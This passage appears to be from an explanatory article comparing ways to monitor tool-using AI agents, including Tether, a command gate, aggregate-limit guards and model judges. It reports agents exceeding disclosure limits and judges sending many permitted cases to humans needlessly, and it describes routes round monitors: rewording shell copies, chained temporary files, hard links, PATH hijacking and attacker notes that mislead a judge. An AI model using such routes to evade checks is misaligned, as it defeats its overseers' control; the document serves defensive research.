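With typed tools, a copy call has separate fields for its source and destination. The rule can block a file's upload if an earlier call copied the inventory into that file and no later call has rewritten it. This rule allows the first upload and blocks the second.

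With a shell tool, the source and destination are inside the command string. Dogwood can't search for a pattern inside an earlier command, so the rule has to quote the copy command word for word. If the agent instead ran `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which has the same effect, the rule would not match and the inventory would go out.

Copying through a temporary file is harder to check. With typed tools, another rule can link the two copies by the temporary file's name. Dogwood can't express that rule for a shell tool, because its conditions on past events can't extract a file name from a command.

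Even the typed version needs a separate pattern for every sequence of copying tools. If *m* tools can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns. Three tools and up to three copies require 39 patterns, and a chain of four copies matches none of them. A broader rule could block all file writes after the agent reads the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

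AWS's Strands Box, a sandbox built around Dogwood, recovers some of the lost information because its own shell records which files each command reads and writes. Other permitted programs, such as the archiving tool *tar*, run without those records. Sistla and most of the other *Tether* researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind, which compete with AWS, but anyone can confirm from the example that a command string lacks the fields the rule needs.

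### Working out what a command did

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, doesn't try to interpret a command's text. It runs the command and observes the effects:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls.
2. A proxy holds every outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the system calls and requests into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
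4. A policy engine evaluates those actions. If it allows all of them, Tether saves the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also keeps a confidentiality label for each file, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*. After a copy from *s* to *d*,

σ(*d*) = σ(*s*) ⊔ ℓ(*d*)

where ℓ(*d*) is the label for the location of *d*'s folder and ⊔ selects the stricter of the two. The inventory's label therefore follows it through any number of copies. A single rule, "upload only Public files", refuses the second upload and still allows unrelated reports.

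System calls don't show which bytes a program used, so if a program reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A text search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then restricts the agent as if it had read them.

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a model reviews proposed actions.

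| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score is probably optimistic. The table includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, and the researchers refined the policy using traces from the same benchmarks. The attacks were also recorded, so they couldn't adapt to Tether. In a separate test on 10 tasks, a model tried to get past Tether. Its attacks on an early version succeeded 40 percent of the time, partly because that version didn't account for hard links, which give one file a second name. No attacks succeeded after the repairs.

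Sistla and colleagues also estimate that no formal monitor could handle more than a fifth of the runs on each benchmark. An agent might, for example, put malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. Many other runs used databases or background processes. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it can't follow the data through them.

The policy engine is written in Lean, like *Agenra*'s core. The proofs cover general properties of the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal. They also establish seven guarantees for the benchmark policy over action sequences of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. The translation from system calls to actions is tested on randomly generated workflows but not proved correct. If Tether misses a copy, the theorems still hold for the actions it recorded, but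 the file has the wrong label.

For the shop, Tether recovers information about files but not about refunds. It would stop the script in action (b) if the payment provider were not on the task's list of hosts, as an ordinary sandbox would. If the provider were on the list, Tether could track which files the request drew on, but none of its 11 actions represents a payment to a particular account.

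### What a command gate can resolve

A check can also try to work out what a command refers to before the command runs. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, measured the limits of this approach. A separate component expands variables and wildcards and reduces each command to an operation, its targets and the program that performs it. The gate then returns "allow", "ask" or "deny".

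The gate follows symbolic links, which are names that point to other files, so a link doesn't hide a protected target. It can recognize a renamed copy of a program by a fingerprint of its contents if someone maintains a list of known programs. The gate blocks constructions that the component can't resolve, such as pipelines.

But the gate judges each command without accounting for what earlier commands changed. Suppose the first command makes the shell look for programs in an extra folder, where an attacker has put a program called `backup`, and the second command runs `backup`. The gate can't determine which program will run. It also models only the file system, so it can't represent the payment in action (b).

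The gate decided all 61 cases in Jing's main test correctly. Jing wrote both the rules and the cases, so both may overlook the same problems. To check for this, Jing deliberately added 50 faults to the gate, and the tests detected 46. Three of the other four exposed gaps in the test cases, and the fourth depended on which files were present.

Jing also adapted 216 older cases from a Windows benchmark. The gate allowed 30 that should have been refused according to the original answers. In 11 of these, the attack was in a document or script that the adapted case left out. Another nine contained translation mistakes. The last 10 relied on Windows rules that protect files by name. The gate doesn't protect files this way, and only these 10 could be real gaps in its checks.

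In a test of real effects, 65 scripts ran with and without the gate. 25 of them had effects that the policy prohibited when run without the gate, but none did with it, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. Jing then put the same policy into AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which paths a program can use, and eight of the 25 effects still happened. A path rule that lets a program write to a folder can't stop it from destroying the folder's contents. The sample is small, but the test directly measures what a policy can lose when it moves into the operating system.

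### Allowed steps and a forbidden whole

Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to 100 dollars without approval, and the agent refunds the 89 dollars for order 5127 twice. Each refund is under the limit and goes to the right account, but together they return 178 dollars on an 89-dollar order. A check that evaluates each call separately will allow both refunds, while one that keeps a running total for each order will block the second.

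*ToolGuardian* (2026) compared three ways of enforcing rules on tool calls. All three could handle single calls when the relevant facts were available. The paper concludes that the harder problem is plausible actions that become unsafe in combination.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a calendar agent that was allowed to disclose only a limited amount over a whole task. Running on Qwen3-30B, a small open model, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little difference, with 20 violations. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of the harmless runs. Gemma-4, another open model, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

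Some rules can't be enforced by a check just because it remembers earlier actions. Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but what it says must not depend on why the user is busy. The assistant offers ten o'clock when the user has an ordinary meeting, but eleven when the same slot holds a confidential job interview. Both times are free in both cases, so neither offer looks wrong by itself, but the assistant has broken the rule because its offer depends on the confidential reason.

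Pandey and colleagues state the rule for a set *S* of possible runs. For each run *t*, let *L*(*t*) be the request, *D*(*t*) the private information that the assistant may use, and *O*(*t*) what it discloses. The rule requires that

for all *t*, *t*′ in *S*: if *L*(*t*) = *L*(*t*′) and *D*(*t*) = *D*(*t*′), then *O*(*t*) = *O*(*t*′)

They then prove that no monitor can detect violations of this rule from single runs without raising false alarms. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so every run satisfies the rule when considered alone. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag any run, and it misses every violation. The result applies Schneider's point about information flow to agents, and holds however intelligent the monitor is.

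The proof still allows several remedies. A designer can accept false alarms, for example by having the monitor block all disclosures after the assistant has read the private reasons. An auditor can run the assistant on both versions of the calendar and compare the results. The simplest remedy is often to give the assistant only the free and busy times, so that it has no secret to reveal.

Nine models acting as judges behaved much as the proof predicts. When they reviewed the steps of each run separately, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in three. When they could compare both runs, eight detected the violation every time, and the other detected it in 17 of 30 trials. These results don't mean that agents often leak secrets this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 80 runs.

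The result also doesn't rule out a good check on refunds. "Refund only the account that paid" is a rule about a single action, so a check with access to the order can enforce it. But the result is one reason to be wary of calling an agent safe because a monitor approved every step. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a related failure among competing agents, where a monitor missed harm that an agent caused through an authorized action.

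### A model as the judge

A language model can use information that is hard to write into a formal rule, such as what the customer asked for. With Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, an administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a model applies them without translating them into a policy language.

When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway between the model and the agent sends the call to the judge, along with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the rules. According to Google Cloud, the call must match the user's intent and comply with the rules. If it fails either test, the gateway replaces it with a denial message before it reaches the agent. One of Google's examples is a rule against automatically refunding more than $75, which would block an $89 refund.

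The judge has a reasonable chance of stopping action (a). The customer reported a missing parcel and never mentioned another account, so refunding a different account doesn't match the request. The judge could notice this even if the rule author hadn't thought of the case.

However, the judge has no access to the shop's order database. Google advises customers to put any facts that a policy depends on into the agent's instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). If the paying account appears only in the result of the order look-up, the judge would have to find it next to the attacker's note, which could then mislead the judge as well as the agent.

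When a model is the judge, Google warns, its verdicts may vary, so the company recommends trying policies in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. It also tells administrators to avoid weak wording such as "Try to avoid" because phrasing affects the judge. Nobody can analyse such a judge completely, as Anderson required, or prove that it never permits a certain refund, as a tool can for ordinary Cedar rules. Google's system also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece.

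In the comparison with Tether, the judge, Auto Mode, missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour isn't visible in the command, and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's written policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs but missed slightly more attacks, because it applied the list of allowed hosts inconsistently.

These weaknesses matter less if the judge can only refuse calls that the fixed rules allow. A mistaken approval by the judge would then leave the shop no worse off than with the rules alone. Google presents its policies this way, as an addition to access control. AgentBouncer, by contrast, lets a model approve operations that its fixed profile doesn't cover, so a mistaken approval can let an attack through.

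### Wrong refusals and approval prompts

Every extra check can also block legitimate work. Tether wrongly blocked 74 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. In 50 of them, the agent had edited a protected system file that the task didn't mention, for example while installing a package, so a cautious operator might want to know about some of these cases. The rate of wrongful blocks also depends heavily on the work. Auto Mode's default rules blocked 5.7 percent of harmless runs on one benchmark and 35.3 percent on the other.

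Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand contains an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but blocks 4.7 percent of harmless runs. In a thousand runs, it blocks one attack and about 47 harmless runs, so about 98 percent of its alarms are false.

If the check asks a person for approval instead of refusing, less work is lost, but the person receives all 48 requests. After dozens of needless requests, many people will probably approve the next one without reading it closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The approval step would then delay harmless work while giving little protection against the attack.

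Jing's study measured needless requests for human review. Three models received 40 cases that the gate allowed. They refused none, but sent 17.5, 27.5 and 65 percent of them to a person. Jing reached the models through an outside service and couldn't confirm which models answered, so the range is more informative than any one figure. The study did not test how people respond to the requests.

Some needless prompts are easy to remove. The gate itself returned "ask" 532 times over Jing's 65 scripts, each time because of a comment or other surrounding text rather than a real action. When the system treated "ask" as a refusal, it blocked all eight harmless scripts. Removing the surrounding text before the check let all eight run, and no prohibited effect got through.

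Whether a person can give a useful answer to an approval request also depends on which layer sends it. The refund tool could send a manager the question, "Send 89 dollars to an account that did not pay for this order?" A sandbox could only request approval for a connection to the payment provider, which the manager would have to grant for every legitimate refund.
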